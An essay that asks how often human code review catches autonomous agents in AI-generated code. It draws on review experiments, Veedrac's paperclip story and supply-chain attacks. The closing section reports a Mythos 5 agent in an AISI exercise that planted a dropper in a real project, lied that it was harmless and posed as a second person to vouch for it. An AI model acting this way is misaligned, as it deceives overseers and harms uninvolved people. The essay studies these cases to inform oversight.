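# How reliably human review catches autonomous components in AI-generated plans and code

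## What is an autonomous component, and why might an ordinary request produce one?

Code review means having someone, usually not the writer, read a proposed change to a program before it goes into use. Software teams rely on it to catch mistakes and, occasionally, sabotage. Large language models (programs that learn from huge quantities of text and produce text in answer to a request) now write much of the code that people review, and they also write plans. Review therefore has a second purpose, which is to give people a chance to find and remove anything dangerous in a model's work before it is used.

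An autonomous component is a part of a plan or program that, once started, chooses its own actions towards an aim based on what it observes, without a person deciding each step. Writers on AI safety are particularly worried about these components, which an AI system may include when somebody asks it for a plan or program. The operator is the person or organisation that asked for the work and decides whether to use it. The reviewer is whoever reads the work before that decision, and is often the same person as the operator. Review protects the operator only if the reviewer notices the component and the operator, knowing it is there, rejects it.

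### Four features

Programmers usually call an autonomous component an agent, but they have long disagreed about what the word means. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, reviewed about ten definitions then in use and found some so loose that every program would count. For example, if receiving input is sensing and producing output is acting, a pocket calculator is an agent. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, recalls in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025) that he asked people on Twitter what they meant by the word and got 211 definitions. He has settled on defining an agent as something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal.

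Franklin and Graesser define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and affects what it will sense later. Every such agent has four properties that also apply to autonomous components: it has an aim, observes, chooses among actions, and keeps running. Having an aim does not require desire. Franklin and Graesser include goals that someone else designed in, which are the usual kind in software.

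Three cases show where the line falls.

| | Nightly backup job | Thermostat | Program that keeps asking a language model what to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has an aim | Yes, a copy of the files | Yes, a set temperature | Yes, stated in the text it sends to the model |
| Observes | Only the files it copies | The temperature of the room | The result of each action it has just taken |
| Chooses among actions | No | Between two, heating on or off | Among any commands the model can write |
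| Keeps running | No, it finishes and waits for the next night | Yes | Yes, until it reaches the aim or a limit |

The backup job resembles the payroll program that Franklin and Graesser use as their standard example of a program that is not an agent. A payroll program's output normally does not affect what it reads next time, and after one run it "goes into a coma" until somebody calls it again. A timer that starts the backup job every night changes little, because the job still does the same thing whatever happened the night before.

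A thermostat meets the definition, an acknowledged minor weakness. But people don't need protection from a thermostat, because anyone who reads its design can see that it will only ever switch the heating on or off.

The third case has no such list. The program sends the model a description of the goal and the current situation, and the model returns a command. The program runs the command, adds the result to the description, sends it all back, and repeats. This loop can take very little code. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *Building effective agents* that agents are typically just language models using tools in a loop, with feedback from their environment. A reviewer can see the goal and the code for the loop, but not the actions, because the model has not produced them yet.

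A program can call a language model without being an autonomous component. Anthropic distinguishes agents from workflows, in which the programmer sets the steps in advance. A program that has a model write an advertisement and then translate it is a workflow because it follows the same steps on every run, even though the wording varies.

A component's task doesn't determine whether it is autonomous. Franklin and Graesser describe Sumpy, a program that looks after a computer's files, and count the part that makes backups as an agent in its own right because it runs continuously, inspects the file system for itself and acts on what it finds. So a line in a plan that reads "back up the files" could refer to a component that is autonomous or one that isn't.

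### The paperclip script

Veedrac's story *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), published on the discussion site LessWrong, shows how an autonomous component might turn up when nobody asked for one. The user in the story has built a very capable text predictor and has several reasons to think it harmless. The user believes that it has no wants, and that it cannot plan because it thinks in bursts worth about ten seconds of human thought. It also does not know what day it is or whom it works for, and none of its ideas are too advanced for a person to check. Veedrac then pauses the story and asks readers which of these reasons fails.

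The user asks the model for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow. The model suggests buying them online and names two shops. When the user asks for a better way, the model answers with a shell script, a series of commands for the computer to carry out, that is fewer than ten lines long.

The script first asks the model for ideas, one per line. For each idea, it sends another request for code to implement it. Then it runs whatever code the model returns. Every request opens with the same two sentences, which state the goal and explain how to call the model again.

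The user takes a few moments to read the script and understands it. Because it might send thousands of emails or place a dozen orders on Amazon, the user decides not to run it and buys the paperclips from a shop instead.

(The user gets the design right and misses a slip in the code. As Veedrac prints the script, one variable has a different spelling the second time it appears, so a computer would leave a blank where the idea should go and the model would receive a request for code to implement nothing. The story carries on as though the script worked, and the slip is probably Veedrac's own.)

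Whether the script is itself an autonomous component is less clear than the story suggests. Veedrac calls it an agent because it has a stated goal and a small routine for pursuing it, and the model does choose the actions. But the script never passes any results back to the model, and it stops at the end of the list of ideas. Anthropic might classify it as a workflow, like the pattern in which one model splits a task into pieces and hands them to others. The two opening sentences make it an autonomous component, because they give every copy of the model the means to write another program, which could look at results and keep going. A reviewer who judged only the printed lines might reasonably call the script a one-off batch of tasks, but would be wrong about what it could become.

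Veedrac then imagines that the user did run the code. It might crash, or it might place a lot of irritating orders and make some progress towards the paperclips. In the version that matters to the story, one copy of the model infers from its instructions that it belongs to a larger, badly coordinated effort and suggests a remedy, such as measuring the time left and passing the figure on. Another copy has to write the code for this, but it cannot alter the parent script, so it writes a new version. More versions follow. One branch starts to store its results in a database, becomes far better organised than the others and shuts them down. By the end, a self-improving system has formed around a model that is no cleverer than it was at the start.

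The story doesn't show how likely any of that is, and a reader can doubt most of it. The argument about review depends only on the first step, in which a request about stationery produces a script that lets a model make decisions.

Veedrac argues that a model could write such a script without wanting anything, including to survive or spread. Training made the model good at producing answers that work. To produce this one, it only had to recognise that language models can turn an idea on a list into a simple program, and estimate that this was an effective way to get ideas carried out. It also needed no inside knowledge of itself, since a line at the top of the conversation describes it as a language model, and it made up a plausible command for calling itself. The tiger in the title is the capacity to find what works, and agents are among the things that work. Veedrac adds in the comments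 that agency is mainly a way of using power, and only secondarily, if at all, a source of it.

If the explanation is right, an operator cannot rule out autonomous components by establishing that a model has no bad motives. Banning the obvious form may not help much either. In Veedrac's scenario, the user forbids the model to call itself, and the model then proposes fetching a different model and giving that one the instructions.

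This scenario was fiction in 2022, but there are now real cases of an ordinary request producing an autonomous component. Willison describes using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to work on his blog. The tool first started a subagent, which is an AI agent that another AI system launches to do part of its task. The first model wrote the subagent's instructions itself, telling it to search thoroughly for the templates, Python code, JavaScript and styling behind one feature of the site. Anthropic's documentation describes this as normal behaviour. When a task matches a subagent's description, Claude hands it over, and the subagent works on it independently and returns the result. Willison left "a goal set by a user" out of his definition of an agent because the goal may come from another model.

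These cases partly support Veedrac. They show a model giving another model a goal and starting it during ordinary work. But Anthropic built this feature deliberately, and the subagent belongs to the working session and reports back to it. That differs from a model leaving such a loop in the finished program, where it would still be running for the operator's customers a month later.

### Planning and carrying out

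The story assumes, as Veedrac had argued, that working out the steps of a plan is one skill and that carrying the plan out, or wanting it carried out, is something separate, called "agency". One commenter objected that people also have to think while they execute a plan, so it is misleading to imagine that every step is worked out first and that agency enters only when somebody starts carrying them out. The commenter saw the same error in an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, that a single line of code separates an AI that only answers questions from one that acts. The commenter said this may be true of an ideally powerful system but confuses people about realistic ones. A broader complaint was that the piece read more like a story than an argument.

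Veedrac answered that the story contains no finished plan of that sort. Its system generates actions one at a time, on demand. Veedrac used "optimising" to mean the ability to find a good next action given what has happened so far, and something can have that ability without being the agent that performs the action. The commenter admitted to not having read the post very carefully, but still thought the concern applied to Veedrac's position as now stated.

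Their positions were closer than either side seems to have realized. Both accept that in realistic cases the thinking continues while the task is carried out. They disagree about whether to call the thinker an agent when something else performs the actions, but this matters little to someone deciding whether to approve a script.

If the commenter is right that acting well in an untidy situation requires thought along the way, then good plans for such situations may include autonomous components. A plan that fixes every step beforehand would be a poor one, so a capable planner has a reason to include something that can keep thinking after the plan has started. This could be a person, but another call to the model is cheaper and available at any hour.

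### The reply and the formula

A skeptic could argue that this scenario isn't worrying for two reasons. Building an agent is rarely the most efficient way to do a bounded task, so a sensible model will seldom propose one. And if a plan did include one, human reviewers would remove it.

The first part of the reply has decent support. Anthropic advises developers to use the simplest solution that works, which may mean no agent at all, and warns that agents cost more and that their errors can compound. The story fits this pattern, since the model first suggested going to a shop and offered the script only after the user pressed for something better. The weak point is the word "bounded", because Anthropic recommends agents for open-ended problems, where nobody can predict how many steps the work will take, and many ordinary requests, such as "find us more customers", are open-ended. How often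 models would propose agents for such work is a question about engineering and costs. The discussion below tests only the second part of the reply.

The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes a defence of software as a mere tool, with Google Maps as the model case. The program works out a route and displays it, and the user can follow it or "discard" it. If AI systems work like that, a person reviews every suggestion before anything is done, and a bad one can be rejected before it has any effect. The user in Veedrac's paperclip story does this and declines to run the script. But that user is a single fictional character who reads carefully, knows some AI safety arguments, and has only a few lines of code to check. A commenter on the story expected that somebody would run such a script anyway, and Veedrac grants that declining would be harder if an intelligent agent were working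 to get its code run.

It helps to have the claim in a form that numbers can bear on. Let *p* be the probability that reviewers notice an autonomous component; this is the detection rate. Let *q* be the probability that operators reject a component, or have it removed, given that somebody has noticed it; this is the rejection rate. Review stops a component only if both things happen, and the probability of that is *pq*. So the component passes with probability

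1 − *pq*.

The same quantity is (1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *q*). The first term covers components that nobody noticed, and the second covers those that somebody noticed and the operator kept.

Suppose reviewers notice 70% of components (*p* = 0.7) and operators reject half of those noticed (*q* = 0.5). Of a hundred components, reviewers miss 30 and operators leave 35 of the other 70 in place, so 65% get through. These numbers are illustrative, not measured, but for any values the share that review stops can't exceed the smaller of *p* and *q*. With *q* at 0.5, half the components would get through even if reviewers noticed all of them. If operators instead rejected everything reviewers pointed out and *p* stayed at 0.7, 30% would get through.

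A component can pass without doing harm. An operator may knowingly keep one because it is useful and has sensible limits, and in the example the operator knows about more than half of the components that pass. The formula overstates how often components pass because it leaves out cases where an operator rejects a whole plan for an unrelated reason and discards an unseen component with it.

The rejection rate, *q*, has to describe the components that reviewers notice. If most of those are labeled "agent", how often operators reject them doesn't predict what operators would do if a sharper reviewer pointed out a component that looks like a maintenance script. Better detection would change the mix of components that reviewers notice, so *q* could rise or fall.

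## How much do human code reviewers miss?

Software researchers have measured for years how often reviewers catch ordinary mistakes, but not how often they catch autonomous components. They usually plant a flaw in a short program, ask developers to review the program, and count how many report the flaw. The two largest experiments described below used four security flaws in total, three of which most reviewers missed when they had no hint.

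### What reviewers do

In *Expectations, outcomes, and challenges of modern code review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) watched 17 Microsoft developers review code, interviewed them, surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers, and sorted 570 review comments by topic. To start a review at Microsoft, a developer bundles the files they changed, writes a short description and chooses reviewers. The reviewers use a tool that highlights the changed lines and lets them comment on particular lines. The developer replies or makes corrections, and the reviewers sign off once they are satisfied. This process is much lighter than the inspections of the 1970s, in which a group went through a program line by line in long meetings.

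Finding defects was the most popular reason for reviewing code, and 44% of the programmers ranked it first. But only 78 of the 570 comments (14%) were about defects, and only five were about security. About twice as many (165) suggested improvements such as clearer code or the removal of unused lines. These counts don't show how much the reviewers missed, since the code may have contained few defects. More worryingly, one senior developer said in an interview that they had seen quite a few reviews in which somebody commented on the formatting and overlooked a security problem.

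The reviewers' main difficulty was understanding the change, including why the author had made it. Of the programmers surveyed, 91% said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said that people who know a file give different feedback, which was mostly described as deeper. They also rated finding defects as the task that needs the most understanding. So a review can look thorough because it has many comments about names and layout, even if the reviewer only half understood the change.

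An operator who reads a program written by an AI system is usually in the weaker position, because the code is new to everybody, but the operator at least knows what was requested.

### Planted flaws

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, gave 146 people, most of them working in software, about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. For 80 of them, the code had an SQL injection flaw, which lets an attacker send commands to a database through an ordinary input. For the other 66, the code didn't check that the number of holiday days an employee wanted to buy was positive, so anyone who asked for minus five days would receive money instead of paying it. Both flaws arise because the program doesn't check what users enter, and both are easy to fix.

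Far more people found the SQL injection than the vulnerability involving negative holidays. The researchers attribute this to textbooks and popular culture, which have made SQL injection familiar, whereas an attack using negative holidays is unfamiliar. They also planted an ordinary bug in both versions, mainly to check that participants were making an effort, and only 76 of the 146 found it.

After this first pass, the researchers revealed that the code contained a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker can exploit), without saying what kind, and invited people who had missed it to look again. Another 20 people found the vulnerability in their code, but 60 still did not, and 45 of those 60 were reviewing the code with the holiday flaw.

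Real reviewers rarely know for certain that a flaw is there. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested a weaker, more realistic hint. Its 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of code that registered users for a web service. The code's two flaws were that it wrote private user data to a log file when an error occurred and that it protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break. One group of 33 got no special instructions. The others learned that the researchers were interested in security issues and received a definition of a vulnerability. Some also got a checklist.

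| Flaw | Found with no hint | Found with a hint | The hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (2021) | 52 of 80 (65%) | 65 of 80 (81%) | A warning that a flaw exists, then a second look |
| No check for negative holidays (2021) | 14 of 66 (21%) | 21 of 66 (32%) | The same |
| Private data in a log file (2022) | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%) | "Look for security issues", given to a separate group |
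| MD5 for passwords (2022) | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%) | The same |

(For the 2021 experiment, the figures with a hint add the people who found the flaw on the second look to those who had found it on the first. The percentages follow from the counts, and in one or two places they differ from those in the published text.)

The only person who found the log-file flaw without a hint worked at a bank that sends its staff warning emails about that mistake. Several people in the same group said they had focused on other things, such as the structure of the code, and a few thought security was somebody else's job.

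Braz and colleagues say of the 2022 result that reviewers with security instructions were eight times as likely to find a vulnerability. This figure is an odds ratio, which compares finds per miss in the two groups. Reviewers found 12% of the flaws without security instructions and 54% with them (the second figure includes the checklist groups), or about four and a half times as many. That is still a very large effect for a short instruction, but reviewers who were looking for security problems in a program that fits on a few screens missed nearly half of the flaws.

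The checklists made no significant difference. One had 22 questions and the other had seven, all relevant to the code under review. Both had items that pointed to the two planted flaws. With the shorter list, 19 of 41 people found the log-file flaw and 28 found the MD5 flaw, compared with 19 and 25 with the instruction alone. The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit, and a few participants admitted that they had ignored the list or read it only after the review. But a list that comes so close to naming the flaw should have helped more. Lack of knowledge may explain why it didn't, since someone who believes that MD5 is safe can answer a question about weak encryption and move on.

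Braz and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which 30 hired developers reviewed the security of a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None of them found all seven, and more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate.

The participants were volunteers with nothing at stake, reading unfamiliar code on a website, so they may have missed more than they would at work. Braz and colleagues acknowledge that people pay more attention when more depends on the result. But the experiments also made some things easier than they are at work. The programs were short and self-contained, each with a single purpose, and the researchers dropped participants who had barely tried. It isn't clear whether, overall, the experiments overstate or understate how much reviewers miss at work.

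### Real reviews that failed

Evidence from a working project avoids some of these problems. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, studied Chromium OS, an open-source operating system that requires every change to be reviewed. They searched the comments in 404,878 reviews for security-related words, checked the results by hand, and identified 516 reviews that had caught a security flaw. They then traced fixed bugs back to 374 reviews that had approved a change containing a security flaw.

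It would be a mistake to divide 516 by the total of 890 and announce a detection rate of 58%. The researchers collected the two groups separately, and neither group includes flaws that nobody has discovered yet. The useful comparison is between kinds of flaw:

| Kind of flaw | Caught in review | Missed in review |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release a resource such as memory | 71 | 4 |
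| Missing or faulty check on input | 9 | 72 |
| Faulty access control (who may do what) | 8 | 58 |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |

Reviewers tended to catch flaws they could recognise from a few lines and miss those that require running the program or understanding a large part of it. The search may exaggerate this difference, because it could find only catches that reviewers had described in the expected words. But reviewers also often overlooked missing input checks in the holiday experiment, where the researchers knew who had seen the flaw and who had reported it.

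Paul and colleagues then looked for features of a review that predicted whether the reviewer would catch a flaw. Reviewers were more likely to miss a flaw when the change touched more directories, and more likely to catch one when the author was fixing a bug. Reviewers who had done more reviews were more likely to miss flaws, whereas in the holiday experiment, people who reviewed code more often did better. Perhaps the busiest reviewers on a large project get the hardest changes, or have the least time for each, but we can't tell from the data.

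In the Chromium OS data, the number of reviewers made no significant difference to whether they caught the flaw. If each reviewer independently had the 7-in-33 chance of noticing the MD5 flaw that people had without a hint, three reviewers would be enough for a slightly better than even chance that somebody noticed it. For the log-file flaw, at 1 in 33, it would take 23 reviewers. Adding real reviewers helps less than this calculation suggests, because people with similar training overlook similar things.

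### Looking without seeing

Operators usually know that an AI system wrote the code they are reviewing, which might make them more careful. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four files of about 77 lines each. Human developers had written all the original code before AI coding tools became common. The researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool and rotated the labels, so that some participants saw a passage with a label and others saw the same passage without one.

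Participants looked at the labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% in the more complex code. Khojah and colleagues also measured how far the eyes jumped between resting points, since shorter jumps suggest closer reading. By this measure, the label did not make people more thorough. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not score who found them, so the study doesn't show whether the extra time helped people find faults.

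Each label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 participants used it in their review, either as a requirement to check the code against or as background. The prompt gives some of the reason for a code change, which the Microsoft reviewers found the hardest information to get.

Looking more does not guarantee that reviewers will notice more, because people can look straight at something and miss it while searching for something else. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules, which are small, round, pale growths that can be cancerous. They had added a picture of a gorilla to the last scan. It was 48 times the size of an average nodule, and it was neither round nor pale. Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not notice it, and eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had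 looked straight at it.

In the holiday experiment, 70 participants missed the ordinary bug on the first pass. When the researchers asked them to look again for a vulnerability, none of those who did reported the bug, though some may have noticed it and thought it irrelevant by then. The warning clearly helped people find vulnerabilities without helping them find anything else. Braz and colleagues do not dwell on this result, but it is what one would expect if the warning had narrowed people's search. Conversely, some of the people who missed the holiday flaw said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

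*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with the help of reviews written by a language model. The model's reviews changed where the developers looked. The developers found more minor problems but did not find a greater number of serious ones, and they did not save time or feel more confident.

### Rare targets

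Another visual search experiment tested how the rarity of targets affects how often people miss them. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures, to imitate airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything get used to answering "no" and give up sooner.

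The code experiments may understate this problem. Every program contained a flaw, and each participant reviewed only one, so participants couldn't learn during the session to expect few flaws. They may have brought that expectation from their jobs, but the researchers didn't vary it.

Searching a picture resembles reading code in that a person works through a crowded display with limited attention and has to decide when to stop. But the differences are large. A search for a tool takes seconds, and the searcher knows roughly what the target looks like. A code reviewer has to work out what the code does before any of it can look wrong, and some flaws, such as a missing check, are omissions that can't be found by scanning. Slow, deliberate reading might protect reviewers from the lapses that affect baggage screeners, or the extra mental work might leave less attention for anything unexpected.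 I therefore wouldn't apply the percentages to code review, but the direction of both effects fits what reviewers did in the code experiments and how they explained it.

### What carries over to autonomous components

The flaws in all of these studies were mistakes. No researcher planted an autonomous component, so none of the percentages is an estimate of *p*. Such a component might resemble the dangerous functions that Chromium OS reviewers recognised on sight, or the access-control faults they usually missed.

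The effect of a hint is more likely to carry over, because it concerns the reviewer and not the flaw. It means that *p* isn't a single number. Let *t* be the share of reviews in which the reviewer knows to look for autonomous components, let *p*₁ be the detection rate in those reviews, and let *p*₀ be the rate in the rest. Then

*p* = *t* *p*₁ + (1 − *t*) *p*₀.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that reviewers who know what to look for have a detection rate of 54% and the rest have a rate of 12%, figures borrowed from the 2022 experiment. If a quarter of reviewers know what to look for, the overall detection rate is 0.25 × 0.54 + 0.75 × 0.12, or about 22%, compared with 54% if every reviewer knew.

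A general instruction to look for security problems may not be enough. Braz and colleagues defined a vulnerability for their participants as a weakness that somebody could exploit. A loop that prompts a language model to choose the next step can work exactly as intended without containing such a weakness, so a reviewer looking for one could understand the loop and not report it. Of the 52 people who had missed the holiday flaw, only seven found it after learning that the code contained a vulnerability, presumably because they had no clear idea what to look for. A useful instruction would probably have to describe an autonomous component and explain why it matters.

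Rarity weakens the skeptic's reply, because if sensible models seldom propose autonomous components, reviewers will get little practice, may come to expect none, and will then be less likely to remove the few that appear. Rarity still helps on balance. In the baggage experiment, volunteers missed a larger share of the tools as tools became rarer, but the number missed per hundred pictures fell from about 3.5 to 0.3. Even so, an operator who has reviewed a hundred harmless programs has less reason to trust the next review than the clean record suggests.

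Giving reviewers the right instruction takes little effort, but somebody has to think of it. *Software security during modern code review* (Braz and Bacchelli, 2022) interviewed 10 professional developers, surveyed 182 practitioners, and found that most companies expect developers to check security during reviews without training them to do it. Textbooks have covered security flaws for decades, but far fewer reviewers are likely to have heard that a program might contain an autonomous component nobody asked for.

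## Who found the hidden functions in past software supply-chain attacks?

The review experiments used mistakes planted in short programs. Attackers have hidden whole functions in real software, and there are usually records of who found the functions and how. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker reaches victims through software or updates they already trust, often by tampering with one program that many other programs use. The victims then run code they never asked for. These attacks are therefore a rough guide to what happens when a program has an unrequested part, although only one of them installed an AI agent.

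In five well-known attacks between 2018 and 2026, the attackers got their code into a public release. There is no sign in any of the five that an independent reviewer read and approved the finished code before release. Most of the discoveries began when somebody noticed odd behaviour and looked for the cause.

### event-stream

JavaScript programmers download ready-made packages from npm, a public registry. The packages that a program installs and runs are its dependencies. The package event-stream helps programs handle flows of data, and 3,931 other packages depended on it in 2018, according to *A Post-Mortem of the Malicious event-stream backdoor* (Grander and Tal, 2018). The author of event-stream, Dominic Tarr, had released nothing new for about two years. When a stranger with the username right9ctrl offered to help, Tarr gave them full publishing rights.

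On 9 September 2018 the new maintainer of event-stream added a dependency, flatmap-stream, which was harmless at the time. On 5 October a version of flatmap-stream with hidden code came out, and new installations of event-stream began to fetch it automatically. This required no further change to event-stream, so its users had no new change to review. The hidden code looked for Copay, a bitcoin wallet, and stole the private keys of accounts that held more than 100 bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash. It had no effect in any other setting, as npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) explains, so most people who ran it had nothing to notice.

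The malicious code in flatmap-stream called an outdated function, which caused a recent version of Node.js, the software that runs such programs, to print a warning. On 29 October a developer named Jayden Seric saw the warning while using another tool, nodemon, and reported it under the title *Deprecation warning at start*. The first replies treated it as an ordinary bug, though one included a trace to the exact position in flatmap-stream. On 20 November another user suspected an attack, and npm removed the package six days later. Grander and Tal put the downloads by then at 8 million, and think the code would probably have gone unnoticed for a long time without the warning.

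Somebody read the code and recognised it 46 days after the release, but that person had a file name and a line to start from.

### SolarWinds

SolarWinds sells Orion, a product that companies and government agencies use to monitor their networks. In 2020, tampered Orion updates gave Russian spies what Reuters (2026) calls sweeping access to US government networks. The intruders had broken into the system that builds Orion from its source code and added a back door there, so SolarWinds' programmers could not have found it by reviewing their source code. The updates went out from March that year with the company's valid signature, and up to 18,000 customers installed them.

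Once active, the back door made its messages look like Orion's telemetry, the usage data that the product sends to its maker. This is disguised functionality, a function presented as something more ordinary than it is. A network administrator who noticed the traffic would have had an innocent explanation for it.

FireEye, a security company that used Orion, discovered the hidden function while investigating a break-in to its own systems. One clue was that an employee did not recognise a second phone registered to their account. FireEye traced the intrusion to its Orion server, analysed the software's code, and announced the discovery on 13 December, more than eight months after the first tampered update.

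The back door might have been found earlier. The journalist Kim Zetter reported in *Wired* in 2023 that the US Department of Justice had noticed strange traffic from an Orion server in May 2020, and that SolarWinds' engineers had looked for a flaw in their code without finding one. Unlike most reviewers, they had a specific reason for suspicion. But the back door wasn't in the source code, so they couldn't have found it by reading that code.

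### xz Utils

Most Linux systems include xz Utils, a set of file-compression tools. A volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it for years when an account named Jia Tan began contributing useful work in 2021. Other accounts, probably invented for the purpose, complained that Collin was too slow and needed help. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in February 2024 released a version with a back door. It would have let anyone with a secret key run commands on affected machines through SSH, the usual way to log in to a remote computer.

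The second maintainer, normally a safeguard, was the attacker in this case. An outsider reading the public source code would have missed one necessary piece, which was only in the package prepared for download.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the back door while measuring something else. Logins to his test machine were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than they should. He also remembered odd errors from a memory-checking tool a few weeks earlier. Freund traced the delay to xz Utils and published a warning on 29 March 2024, 34 days after the compromised release. By then the back door had reached test versions of several Linux distributions, but few machines in everyday use.

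### Shai-Hulud

In September 2025, a worm quickly spread to hundreds of npm packages. Each tampered package searched the computer of whoever installed it for passwords and access keys, posted them in a public repository on the code-sharing site GitHub, and used any npm key it found to publish tampered versions of that person's own packages. The worm became known as Shai-Hulud, the name the attackers gave the repositories, after the giant worms in the novel *Dune*.

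Of the older cases, this one comes closest to an autonomous component. The code was written to achieve a goal, checked what was available on each machine, and kept running without anyone directing it. But it repeated the same fixed procedure on every machine, so its range of choice was closer to a thermostat's than to that of a program that uses a language model to choose its next step.

The attacker used a stolen key to publish the tampered versions directly to the registry, so no reviewer saw them first. Daniel dos Santos Pereira, a software engineer, publicly raised the alarm about a day after the earliest ones appeared. The attack was very easy to spot once people were looking, because it published its victims' secrets under its own name. A second wave in November infected hundreds more packages.

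### Cline and OpenClaw

The four attacks above added code that stole things or opened a backdoor. In February 2026, someone used the same kind of route to install an AI agent, without disguising it.

Cline is an open-source coding agent that uses a language model to edit files and run commands for developers. Its command-line edition is installed from npm. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, an unauthorized person published version 2.3.0 of this edition. *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account (Rizwan, 2026), reports that a file-by-file comparison with the previous genuine release found the program identical to the last byte. Only one settings file differed. It had a new version number and an added instruction for npm to install the latest version of OpenClaw right after installing Cline.

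People who had asked for one AI agent also got OpenClaw, a separate open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can use the terminal and the whole disk.

An automated system at StepSecurity, a company that monitors npm for suspicious releases, flagged version 2.3.0 of Cline within 14 minutes. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) describes three signs that set it off. Genuine releases of Cline came from an automated process on GitHub, which attached a signed record linking each package to its source code. Version 2.3.0 came from an ordinary user account and had no such record. Recognizing these two signs didn't require knowing what OpenClaw was, because they concerned how the package had been published. The third sign was the added instruction. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, independently discovered and reported the release.

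After one company detects a bad release, people elsewhere can still install it. Cline published a corrected version at 11:23 and withdrew its support for the bad one at 11:30, according to OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities. The bad release had been up for about eight hours.

The added line was never in the code that Cline's reviewers checked, so none of them had overlooked it. Someone used a stolen token, a digital key that lets its holder publish directly to npm, to publish the release without touching the source code. Review seems to have worked as intended on the changes that reached it. Rizwan says that Cline later checked every change to the main source code over the preceding two months and traced each one to an authorised team member or a reviewed outside contribution.

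However, Rizwan also reports that Khan had found the weakness that exposed the token and told Cline about it privately on 1 January. Cline did nothing about the report until Khan made the problem public on 9 February, then began replacing its keys within half an hour. Somebody deleted the wrong npm token, but the page that staff used to check their work showed no active tokens, so they thought they had finished. The exposed token kept working for another eight days. Khan had noticed the danger 47 days before anyone exploited it, but Cline failed to fix it in time.

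Accounts differ on how much harm the added line did. Rizwan calls OpenClaw a legitimate project that poses no security risk, and OSV lists the severity as low. Likhith calls the added instruction malicious, saying that OpenClaw sets up a background service that keeps running after the user removes Cline and gives an attacker a lasting foothold. A reader commenting on LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) disagrees, writing that OpenClaw can't do anything until somebody supplies the keys that connect it to a language model, and the added line apparently did not supply any. StepSecurity sells protection against such attacks, so it has some reason to describe them in strong terms, while Cline has a reason to play the incident down.

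If the commenter is right, most of the people affected had an unused agent on their computers. That is much less alarming than thousands of active agents, but they had not agreed to install it, and anyone who later connected it to a model would have made it operational.

The number of people affected is also uncertain. The Cline release was downloaded about 4,000 times. The headline that LWN repeats gives this as 4,000 developers' machines, but automated build systems also download packages, and one machine can download the same package several times. Some of the downloads certainly led to installations, since SC Media reports that Microsoft saw a noticeable rise in OpenClaw installations from the Cline release.

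The figure looks less like a surge when compared with Cline's normal traffic. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* quotes a security company's estimate of around 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 in eight hours at a steady rate. People and machines seem to have kept installing Cline much as usual while the extra line was there, as one would expect if hardly any of them opened the settings file.

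They could have opened it, and the line was easy to understand. Endor Labs' *Supply chain attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* recommends that users at least check whether a new version has its signed record, but says this is practical only for packages a developer chooses directly. Those packages may bring in hundreds or thousands of others.

Suppose a model had written a program that installed Cline as a dependency, and a careful reviewer had approved it on 16 February. The reviewer would have seen the name of a popular coding tool. An operator who set up the program the next morning with the latest version of Cline would also have received OpenClaw, although the approved code had not changed.

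### A maintainer who refused

In July 2026 a malicious change reached a human reviewer, but the attempt failed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had given agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network. It had deliberately left them internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project.

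The project was myNetwork, a network scanner. The agent had wrongly concluded that infecting myNetwork would lead to the machine it was supposed to capture, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The agent used an invented name to submit a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainer can accept or refuse. The change contained a dropper, a small program that installs other malicious software.

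The institute credits a human maintainer with catching the code, but Reuters reports that Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, saw it first. He came across the pull request while looking for projects to contribute to and posted a public warning. The agent replied that the change was harmless, then created a second account, posed as a German engineer, and claimed to have examined the change and found nothing wrong.

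Demir began to wonder whether he was accusing an innocent person. He ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude for a second opinion, and decided he had been right. The maintainer agreed and closed the request for security reasons.

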